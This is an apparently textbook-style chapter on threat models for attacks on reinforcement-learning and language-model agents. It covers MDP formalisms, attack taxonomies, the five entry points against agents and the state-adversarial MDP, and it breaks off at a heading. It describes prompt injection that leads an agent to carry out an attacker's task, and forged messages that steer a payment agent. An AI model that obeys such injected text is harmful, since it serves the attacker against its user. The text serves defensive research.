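# Adversarial Threat Models for Sequential Decision-Making and Multi-Agent Systems

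## Agents, environments and the parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Any claim that a system withstands attack depends on a threat model, whether or not it is written down. Machine-learning researchers developed their best-known threat models for programs that take one input and return one prediction, such as the name of the object in a photograph. But many systems now make a series of decisions, including driving systems, game-playing programs and office assistants that run on language models. Each action helps create the situation in which the system acts next, often while other people and programs are acting too. Researchers call this sequential decision-making, and a group of such decision-makers in one environment a multi-agent system.

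Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, no longer recognises it. The classifier receives one photograph and returns one label, and the attack works if the label is wrong. If a car instead drives towards the sign for ten seconds in traffic, its camera records the sign from far off and from close by, and one correct reading may be enough to make the car brake. Braking changes what the camera records next and what the driver behind has to do.

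Rough arithmetic shows how far the two cases come apart. Divide the ten seconds into ten moments and treat each as an independent chance. Stickers that defeat the recogniser nine times in ten keep the sign hidden for the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent. A fake sign that the recogniser accepts only one time in ten registers at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 per cent, and for a car that stores what it has read, once is enough. The attack that looks nine times better on single images does worse on the road. (Real moments are not independent, since the same stickers face the same camera throughout, and that narrows the gap.)

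Some commercial cars store the signs they have read. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to four recent car models for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still registered the sign. The team also tried three published sign-hiding attacks in 30 combinations of attack, sign, car and the model used to design the stickers. Two combinations worked in all three runs and 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks. Memory can explain only part of that drop, because the one car that showed no memory also withstood every attack, and both successes came against a car that had it. The team ran the tests at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park and recorded which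 sign appeared on the car's display, not how the car would have behaved in traffic.

### What a threat model states

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal determines which outcomes count as success. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify malware as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program. Knowledge ranges from full access to the victim's internals to only what any outsider can observe. Capabilities cover what the attacker can change and by how much. An attacker might be able to change every pixel of an image slightly, or one web page among the hundreds that an agent will read.

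For a system that acts over time, an attacker's capability also depends on how long the attack can last. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, therefore calls for specifying an attack's duration and persistence. Duration is whether the influence lasts one step or many, and persistence is whether it survives a refresh of the agent's memory or a round of retraining.

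Without these limits, a claim of robustness cannot be meaningfully tested. An attacker with no limits can rewrite the victim's program or cut down the stop sign, so an unqualified claim of robustness is false. If the defender may rule each successful attack out of bounds afterwards, no experiment can count against the claim. Carlini and colleagues likewise describe a defence without a threat model as often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. The stated limits also apply to critics. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size, an attack that uses a different kind of change may be an important finding, but it does not refute the claim.

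An unstated assumption about the attacker can make a defence look stronger than it is, as a recent case from outside the study of agents shows. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, and a company may want to prevent rivals from doing this with its model. A defence called antidistillation sampling alters the model's answers so that a student learns less from them. Its designers tested it against an attacker who asks each of 5,231 mathematics questions once and trains on the unedited replies. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, let the attacker first delete the repetitive passages that the defence tends to leave in the replies. This needs no extra questions and no knowledge of the defence, and it raised the student's accuracy well above the level in the original tests.

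Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describe results in the field as routinely incomparable because papers do not share assumptions and methods. For example, an attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be weaker than one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time if the first attacker could read the victim's code.

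### The loop of observation, action and reward

Describing what an attacker can touch requires names for the system's parts. For systems that act, these names usually come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. One run from start to end is called an episode.

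The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of this loop for a single agent. In the form that Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, use for the security of reinforcement learning, it has four components:

- S, the set of states the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
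- R, the rule that assigns a reward to each transition.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. A policy may be deterministic or may give each action a probability, π(a | s).

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

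G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it starts in s, takes action a, which may depart from the policy, and follows the policy from then on.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. If the car brakes, it loses a little time (reward −1) and crosses safely at the next step (reward 10). If it drives on, it loses nothing now (reward 0), but at the next step it crosses safely with probability 0.8 (reward 10) and collides with probability 0.2 (reward −100). The episode then ends in either case.

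Q(approach, brake) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

Q(approach, drive on) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100) = −10.8

For a policy that always brakes, V(approach) is 8. For a policy that brakes nine times in ten, it is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10.8) = 6.12. An attacker who makes the always-braking car drive on once in this state raises its immediate reward by 1 but lowers its expected return by 18.8, so someone who scored only the attacked step would record an improvement.

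An agent seldom observes the whole state. For example, a car's camera image doesn't show a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. A partially observable MDP models this by adding a set of possible observations and a rule that links them to the true state. The policy then has to base its actions on the history of observations. The gap between state and observation matters for security because an attacker can change what the agent observes without changing the state itself.

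### Several agents in one environment

Other drivers have their own goals and see the road from their own positions. The partially observable stochastic game (POSG) extends the model to n agents. Each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ, observations Ωᵢ and reward function Rᵢ. The next state is drawn from P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), so it depends on the current state and every agent's action. An observation function O determines what each agent observes of the new state.

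A multi-agent setting is cooperative, competitive or mixed, depending on how the agents' rewards are related. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) call a setting cooperative when all agents share the same reward. Competitive settings include the zero-sum case, in which one agent's gain is another's loss. A match between two teams is mixed, since teammates share a reward and opponents compete for it. Road traffic is also mixed, because drivers compete to get ahead but all want to avoid a crash. What counts as an attack depends on the setting. For example, lowering another player's reward is ordinary play in chess but sabotage in a team with a common reward.

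Each agent's environment includes the other agents. When they change their policies, the same action in the same situation has different effects than before, so a single-agent MDP with fixed transition probabilities no longer describes that environment. Standen and colleagues note that learning algorithms often work in practice despite this, although their convergence guarantees assume a stationary environment.

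### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and includes the results in the next input. It fits the same loop. Its observations are the text it reads, such as the user's request, a web page, a file or an error message. Its actions are replies and tool calls, which are commands that the surrounding software executes, for example to run a search or send an email.

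*ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state into the environment and the history of the interaction so far. The environment includes files, databases and tools, and the agent's tool calls may alter it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) divides the policy into the language model and the scaffold, which is the software that manages prompts, tools and memory. An attacker may therefore change how an agent behaves without altering the model.

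An episode is one such run, which in *EnvRL* (2026) ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a maximum number of steps. Of these terms, reward fits least well. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains its agents on a single reward at the end of each run and omits the discounted sum. In everyday use there may be no reward signal, in which case "return" has to mean whatever measure of success the user or tester applies.

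Memory carries state from step to step. The simplest kind is the growing history that the model rereads at every call. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) treats memory as a separate component, with a rule that computes its next contents from its current contents and new information. This description is more useful for security because it shows where false information can enter at one step and affect the agent many steps later.

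In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a language-model agent reads, so that the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

Prompt injection changes the victim's observations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) specifies the goal, capabilities and knowledge of an attacker who does this. The attacker wants the agent to carry out the attacker's task while it works on a legitimate user's request. The attacker can replace selected observations with their own text, but cannot alter the request, the agent's chosen actions, the model's weights or the software that executes the actions. The attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. One version of this attacker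 writes the text in advance. A stronger version watches how the deployed agent responds and revises the text, so a defence that stops the prepared text may still fail. Neither version can change a tool call after the model has issued it, so a good result under this threat model is not evidence of safety against an attacker who can.

### Training time and execution time

A threat model also has to specify when the attacker acts. During training time, data or rewards are still changing the policy. During execution time, also called deployment, inference or test time, the agent acts on the policy it has. Behzadan and Munir use this distinction to classify attacks. An attacker at training time corrupts what the system learns from, which is called poisoning, while an attacker at execution time supplies inputs that cause a trained model to make errors.

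A backdoor attack requires the attacker to plant a behaviour during training and present its trigger later, perhaps months after the system has passed its tests.

Attacks on training and attacks on deployment are hard to separate when a system keeps learning while in use. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it update itself from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours by talking to it, and Microsoft took it down. A language-model agent with a lasting memory raises a similar difficulty even if its weights stay fixed, because the records it writes in one session can shape what it does in the next.

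## What threat models for single predictions assume

The usual vocabulary for attacks on machine learning grew out of work on spam filters and other security software. A spam filter reads one message and decides whether to block it, and a spammer tries to make it decide wrongly. Researchers later applied this vocabulary to image classifiers and language models. Much of it also works for agents, but some terms lose their meaning once a victim's outputs affect its later inputs.

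### From spam filters to a standard scheme

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained system already makes.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, as when spam reaches the inbox. An availability attack makes the system block so much harmless material that people can no longer use it normally.
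- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, such as a single email from a competitor. An indiscriminate attack succeeds if any of a wide class of inputs goes wrong.

Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack. In a causative integrity attack, for example, a spammer might first send harmless messages that use the same words as a planned advertisement. If the filter only counts words, and its owner retrains it on these messages, it may later let the advertisement through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added a third kind of security violation, loss of privacy, in which the attacker uses a system's responses to infer confidential information about its users or training data.

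*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) organizes these threat models around the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. It represents the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features the system uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker may know only X and f, and can train a substitute model on similar data to plan the attack. Even a black-box attacker can guess some details, such as that an animal classifier learned from pictures of animals. Capability covers which data the attacker can influence and what the changes must preserve. For example, disguised malware must still run. The paper limits the framework to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known correct answers.

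The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST keeps this structure for what it calls predictive AI. The attacker's goal is to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, and knowledge is again white-box, grey-box or black-box. The taxonomy lists six capabilities:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training examples;
- model control, the power to change the model's parameters;
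- testing data control, the power to alter inputs to the deployed model;
- label limit, which is really a restriction: the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples;
- source code control, the power to modify the learning software or the libraries it uses;
- query access, the power to submit inputs and see the predictions.

All six concern how someone builds the model, what goes into it or what predictions come out, but not what happens after a prediction. This omission usually matters little for a spam filter.

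### The attack as an optimisation problem

For an attack on a single input, researchers usually write the attacker's task as follows:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and δ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to it. The model f turns the altered input into a prediction, and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the prediction gets further from y. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε, the largest size allowed, is the whole attack budget in this formula.

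The size of a change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ₀ "norm" is the number of pixels changed. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightnesses from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has size 0.3 in ℓ∞, 8.4 in ℓ₂ and 784 in ℓ₀. A sticker that turns 20 white pixels black has sizes 1, about 4.5 and 20. The sticker is the larger change in ℓ∞ but the smaller in ℓ₂ and ℓ₀, so a threat model has to specify the norm as well as ε.

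Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight and summing the results. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker's best move is to shift every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it falls by 3.92, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the brightness range. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.) For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, moves the pixels that way, and repeats the process several times.

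The norm limit stands in for the idea that a person would not notice the change. It also lets a tester score thousands of altered images without asking anyone to look at them, because if the change is small enough, the tester can assume that the correct label is still y.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The standard score in those papers is the expected error rate under attack:

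E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ~ ₚ [ 1( f(x + δ*) ≠ y ) ]

The tester draws inputs and labels from a distribution p and finds the most damaging change δ* for each input. The score is the fraction of changed inputs that the model gets wrong, so it is an average over inputs, each under its own worst-case attack. Finding the true worst case is NP-hard in general, so testers use approximate searches, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found less robust than their designers had reported.

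### Eight assumptions, and an agent that breaks them

The formula and the score depend on eight assumptions, each of which can fail for a language-model agent that pays a company's suppliers. Such an agent reads invoices, looks up orders in a database, emails suppliers with questions and issues payments.

A threat model for single predictions assumes one input, x, and one output, f(x), so the attack is over as soon as the model answers. But an attacker who gets the payment agent to accept a forged invoice still gains nothing if the next database lookup finds no matching order. An attack can also succeed without any single output being wrong, as when ten payments each pass every check but together exceed what the company ordered.

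The label y stands for a correct answer that doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Barreno and colleagues assume that the defender can obtain true labels, for example by having people sort messages by hand, and Huang and colleagues evaluate a classifier by comparing f(x) with y for each data point. But if the payment agent holds a doubtful invoice for a day, that decision is good if the agent reads the supplier's reply the next day, and bad if it forgets and the company owes a late fee. Unlike a fixed y, the action value Q(s, a) can reflect this difference, because it depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards.

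The limit ε applies to each input separately. If an attacker can raise the amount on any invoice by at most 1 per cent, the company can lose up to £20 on one £2,000 invoice and up to £1,000 on fifty of them, even though each change stays within ε. A limit on the number of altered invoices would distinguish the two cases, but the formula doesn't include one.

The distribution p stays the same whatever the model answers. Biggio and Roli likewise let the attacker optimise the altered samples "one at a time, independently". A black-box attacker may choose each query based on the last answer, but the classifier's answer does not change what its other users send it. The payment agent's outputs, however, affect its later inputs. If an attacker gets the agent to write to a false address even once, the attacker writes the replies and no longer needs to tamper with anything.

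The formula assumes that f stays the same from one input to the next. The taxonomies rely on this assumption less, since they have a separate branch for attacks on training, and Barreno and colleagues expect the defender to retrain from time to time. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a network monitor whose owner retrained it regularly. The attacker added misleading traffic and increased it by 5 or 15 per cent a week, and within a few weeks the monitor missed far more attacks. The payment agent can change without retraining. If it records in its notes that a supplier has a new bank account, the same invoice will lead to a different payment next week.

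The attacker appears only as δ, something added from outside to a clean input. NIST's list is wider, since model control and source code control would cover a dishonest company that supplied the model. Neither δ nor NIST's list quite fits a supplier's sales agent that bargains with the payment agent over prices. The sales agent's messages are the input, so there is no clean x from which to measure δ, and it may do harm using only messages it is entitled to send.

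The formula also has a single f, so it represents only one victim. Suppose a second agent approves large payments based on the first agent's summaries. A forged invoice may make a summary only slightly misleading, and the second agent may then approve the payment because that is the correct decision given what it has read. A test of either agent alone could miss the attack. This problem is older than agents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger pipelines.

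Finally, the expression 1(f(x + δ*) ≠ y) counts every mistake as 1. An attack that delays 20 of 1,000 invoices by an hour scores 2 per cent, while one that sends a single payment of £400,000 to a thief scores 0.1 per cent. Barreno and colleagues' framework can correct for this by assigning a cost to each combination of input, true label and predicted label, but it still adds up costs one input at a time. The company might recover a misdirected payment while it has a record of the transfer, and deleting an old record might do no harm in itself. If the agent makes the payment and then deletes the record of it, the loss is greater than the sum of the two separate costs.

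Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. Unequal harms need only better weights, and a limit on the number of altered inputs is easy to add. The repair is harder when the correct answer depends on later behaviour, because the tester has to run the agent to the end of the episode, and sometimes past it, before scoring anything.

### Do real attackers keep to small changes?

Some researchers doubt that the formula describes real attacks even on classifiers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems or to models outside vision. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over,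 which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright detector, because viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate the cropping.

The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model with what was then the best defence for images of handwritten digits, built to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When attackers could change background pixels freely but had to leave the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also fooled the model, typically after six attempts and without access to its internals.

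The paper also describes an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes to inputs make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees about how much weight to give such errors. He thinks it matters more for security whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended model is a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

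Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradient-based attacks. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small sample of the rest they found tricks that had been known for decades. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing data is weak evidence that nobody uses gradient attacks, because an attack that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain pages.

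Apruzzese and colleagues also object to how attack papers measure the resources an attacker needs, which is usually by counting queries to the victim. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their own expertise, and the query count leaves out the time they spent thinking. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and three of them gave a cost in money.

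Collections of real-world attacks also need careful interpretation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases taken mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. One problem it identifies is that academics carried out some of the attacks on real products without malice. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not who would want to carry it out. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that real attackers lack access to the model's gradients, and that blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are more practical.

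The usual reply is that a defender should learn how the system fails against the strongest attacker, even if no such attacker has appeared yet. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, and Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker's capabilities than underestimate them. Biggio and Roli recount a case that supports this view. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of malicious files against a PDF malware detector, and suggested that the detector's nonlinear design protected it. Biggio and his colleagues then used gradients to attack nonlinear models directly. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that such detectors were vulnerable, which meant that their first attack had rarely succeeded because it was weak.

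An attacker without gradients may still achieve the same result. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would try random changes and keep the best one at each step, which is a less guided version of the same search.

This reply is a good defence of giving the attacker full knowledge, but it does little to justify the norm limit. A test can give the simulated attacker more knowledge than most real attackers have, yet set ε so small that it rules out changes anyone could make with a marker pen. Gilmer and colleagues report that the small-norm problem began partly as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other attacks. By 2018, they did not seem to. The mismatch between the norm limit and what real attackers can do is greater for language-model agents, because an attacker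 who controls a web page can replace all of its text.

### How official schemes treat agents

The NIST taxonomy covers language models in a separate part on generative AI, which drops some of the older assumptions. It adds resource control, the power to alter documents or web pages that a model will later read, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In such an attack, the attacker is a third party, and the person harmed is often the model's user. The taxonomy also adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which someone gets around a developer's restrictions on a model.

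In the two-paragraph section "Security of Agents", Vassilev and colleagues define the term, then explain that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them and that tools add new risks, such as an attacker running code or extracting data through a hijacked agent. They say research on the subject is still in its early stages. The section does not discuss how long an attack lasts, how its effects build up or what happens when several agents interact.

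In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for help with these questions in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covers only agents that can cause persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots. CAISI asks which threats affect multi-agent systems in particular, how to manage an agent's dealings with other agents, and how far developers can undo unwanted sequences of actions. Each question concerns something the single-input formula leaves out. The request also covers harm from models that no attacker has tampered with, such as models that pursue the wrong objective. NIST's definition of security includes such harm, but a threat model that begins with an attacker does not.

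The AI search company Perplexity was among those who replied. In a version of that reply, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents change core assumptions about the separation of code from data, the boundaries of authority and how predictably a program behaves. Perplexity runs agents for millions of users, so it knows these systems well and has a commercial interest in how officials regulate them. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents chose to take part, and NIST had especially invited developers, deployers and security researchers, so their agreement is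 weak evidence of how common or costly attacks on agents are.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) promised research and guidelines on agents and backed industry-led standards.

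## Where an attacker can enter the loop between agent and environment

In the formula for attacks on single inputs, the attacker can only add a change δ to the input. When the victim is an agent, an attacker can also interfere with its actions or with the messages it exchanges with other agents, or act in the same environment. Each point of entry requires a different kind of access.

### Five points of entry

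Standen and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on attacks against agents that have finished training, and on defences against such attacks. They distinguish five "attack vectors". Each could threaten the agent that pays a company's suppliers, or the second agent that approves its large payments:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation attack | What the victim perceives | The scene in front of a sensor, or the sensor and its data | Raising the amount on an invoice before the agent reads it |
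| Action attack | An action the victim has already chosen | The machinery or software that carries out actions | Swapping the account number in a payment the agent has issued |
| Altered message | A genuine message on its way between agents | A position on the network between sender and receiver | Editing the summary that the payment agent sends for approval |
| Forged message | Nothing that exists; the attacker adds a new message | A channel on which the victim accepts messages | Sending the approving agent an invented summary |
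| Adversarial policy | The state of the environment, through permitted moves | A place in the environment | Bargaining in a way that leads the agent to overpay |

Standen and colleagues call altered messages "communication perturbation", forged messages "malicious communications", and adversarial policies "natural adversarial examples". They found many observation attacks, but only five papers on action attacks, two on altered messages, and two on forged messages.

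An attacker can often change an observation without touching the victim, for example by placing a small, conspicuous patch where a camera will record it. Other observation attacks rotate the camera or shift the colours in its images. These changes are large, but a person would adapt to them easily.

Attacks on actions usually require deeper access than attacks on observations. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* that attackers can rarely control a victim's actions and can more realistically disturb its observations. Their own attacker is allowed to override an agent's actions while preparing the attack, but not while carrying it out. The argument is plausible for robots but weaker for language-model agents, whose tool calls pass through other software, and often across a network, before they take effect.

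An attacker has to intercept a message to alter it, but the altered message still comes from a trusted sender. Agents that learn to communicate by trial and error may develop messages that mean nothing to people, so an attacker could rewrite them completely without a human reader noticing. An attacker can forge a message without intercepting one, but a victim that checks the sender is more likely to reject a forged message than an altered one.

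An adversarial policy needs the least access, since the attacker only has to take part. In *SUB-PLAY* (2024), for example, the attacker observes only part of the game and, according to the *SUB-PLAY* slides, cannot tamper with the environment or the victim's observations. Standen and colleagues consider adversarial policies the most feasible of the five attacks but also the most difficult and least effective. This ranking is their judgement, and they call for research to measure each attack's impact.

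The five entry points overlap. Sending a message is an action, and the receiver gets it as part of an observation. If one robot signals to another by how it moves, interfering with the signal counts as an observation attack. A threat model needs to specify which component the attacker has reached.

### False observations as a decision problem

The usual model of an observation attack is the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP. The function ν(s) gives the false state that the victim sees when the true state is s, and the set B(s) contains the false states that the attacker may choose from. Each step then runs as follows:

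1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker shows the victim ν(s), a member of B(s).
3. The victim draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment moves from the true state s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the reward depends on what really happened.

If an attacker falsifies a car's GPS position, the car steers correctly for the false position and may hit a wall. A partially observable MDP doesn't capture this attack because its sensor errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker can choose the errors after studying the victim's policy.

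Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. If the victim's policy is fixed too, the attacker and victim together behave like a single agent with a different policy, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes. To find the most damaging ν, Zhang and colleagues treat the victim as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP:

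- its states are the states of the original environment;
- its actions are the false states ŝ that the attacker can show;
- its transition probabilities are Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a), which average over what the victim might do on seeing ŝ;
- its reward is the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed.

The proof gives false states outside B(s) a penalty so large that the best attack never uses them. Standard results about MDPs then apply. A best attack exists, it needs no randomness, and the victim's value under it satisfies

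Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for Ṽ converges to the solution, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

This equation differs from the single-input case because it contains no correct label and because the term γṼ(s′) adds later damage to the attacker's objective. At the junction, an attacker who minimised only the immediate reward would let the car brake, while the best attacker makes it drive on.

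An optimal attack may be hard to find even if it exists. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to compute optimal attacks in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. But when observations are camera images, the attacker must choose among an enormous number of false images at every step. Chen and colleagues report that training the attacker by reinforcement learning works well when states have few dimensions. For larger problems, they describe a two-step method that first picks a harmful action and then searches for a false observation that makes the agent take it.

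When the victim has memory, the attacker's problem is still an MDP, but it grows again because its state has to include everything the victim remembers. For a language-model agent, that means the whole history in its current input and any stored notes.

### Why there may be no best memoryless defence

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which this fails under an observation attack.

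The environment has three states, and in each the agent can stay or move on. Moving leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 whenever it moves out of state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3, and otherwise earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other. Under the best attack, the policies below have these values:

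| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Move half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move one time in ten | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Move one time in a hundred | 43 | 85 | 71 |

(Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows. The last two come from the same equations.)

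Without an attacker, the policy in the top row is perfect and earns 100 from any state. The attacker makes it choose the wrong action every time by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so it stays, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so it moves. Any deterministic policy that reacts differently to different observations fails in the same way. The only other deterministic policies are always staying and always moving. Tossing a coin also ignores the observation, but it has a value of 50 from each of the three states, and no deterministic policy matches that from all three.

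No random policy is best from every state either. A policy that was would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, because always staying earns that much. If it ever moved on seeing state 1, the attacker could show it state 1 while it was in state 2 or 3, and it would earn less than 100. So it would have to stay whatever it saw, and it would then earn nothing from state 1. The last two rows show that moving less often helps in states 2 and 3 but eventually hurts in state 1.

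Researchers usually assume that the permitted changes to a classifier's input don't alter the correct label, so a perfect defence is possible in theory. In the SA-MDP, an attacker can make two states that require opposite actions produce the same observation, and no rule based on that observation alone can be right in both.

The theorem shows only that a memoryless policy that is best from every state may not exist. A designer who knows where episodes start can still look for the policy that does best from there. The attacker in the example is also unusually strong, because it can show the agent the same false observation in states that need different actions. If it couldn't, the agent could always work out what to do.

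Memory can also help. In the three-state example, an agent that knows where it started and remembers its own moves can calculate its position, ignore the false observations and earn the full 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying policies that use history. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* instead treats defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker responds.

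Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss of value is at most c × D, where D is the largest change in the victim's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause (measured by total variation distance), and c = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|. In the three-state example c is 19,802, although no policy there can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about half a percentage point. Its main use was to motivate a training penalty on such changes, which made agents considerably more robust in experiments on video games and simulated robots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead trains the agent and an attacker in alternation.

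### Attacks on actions

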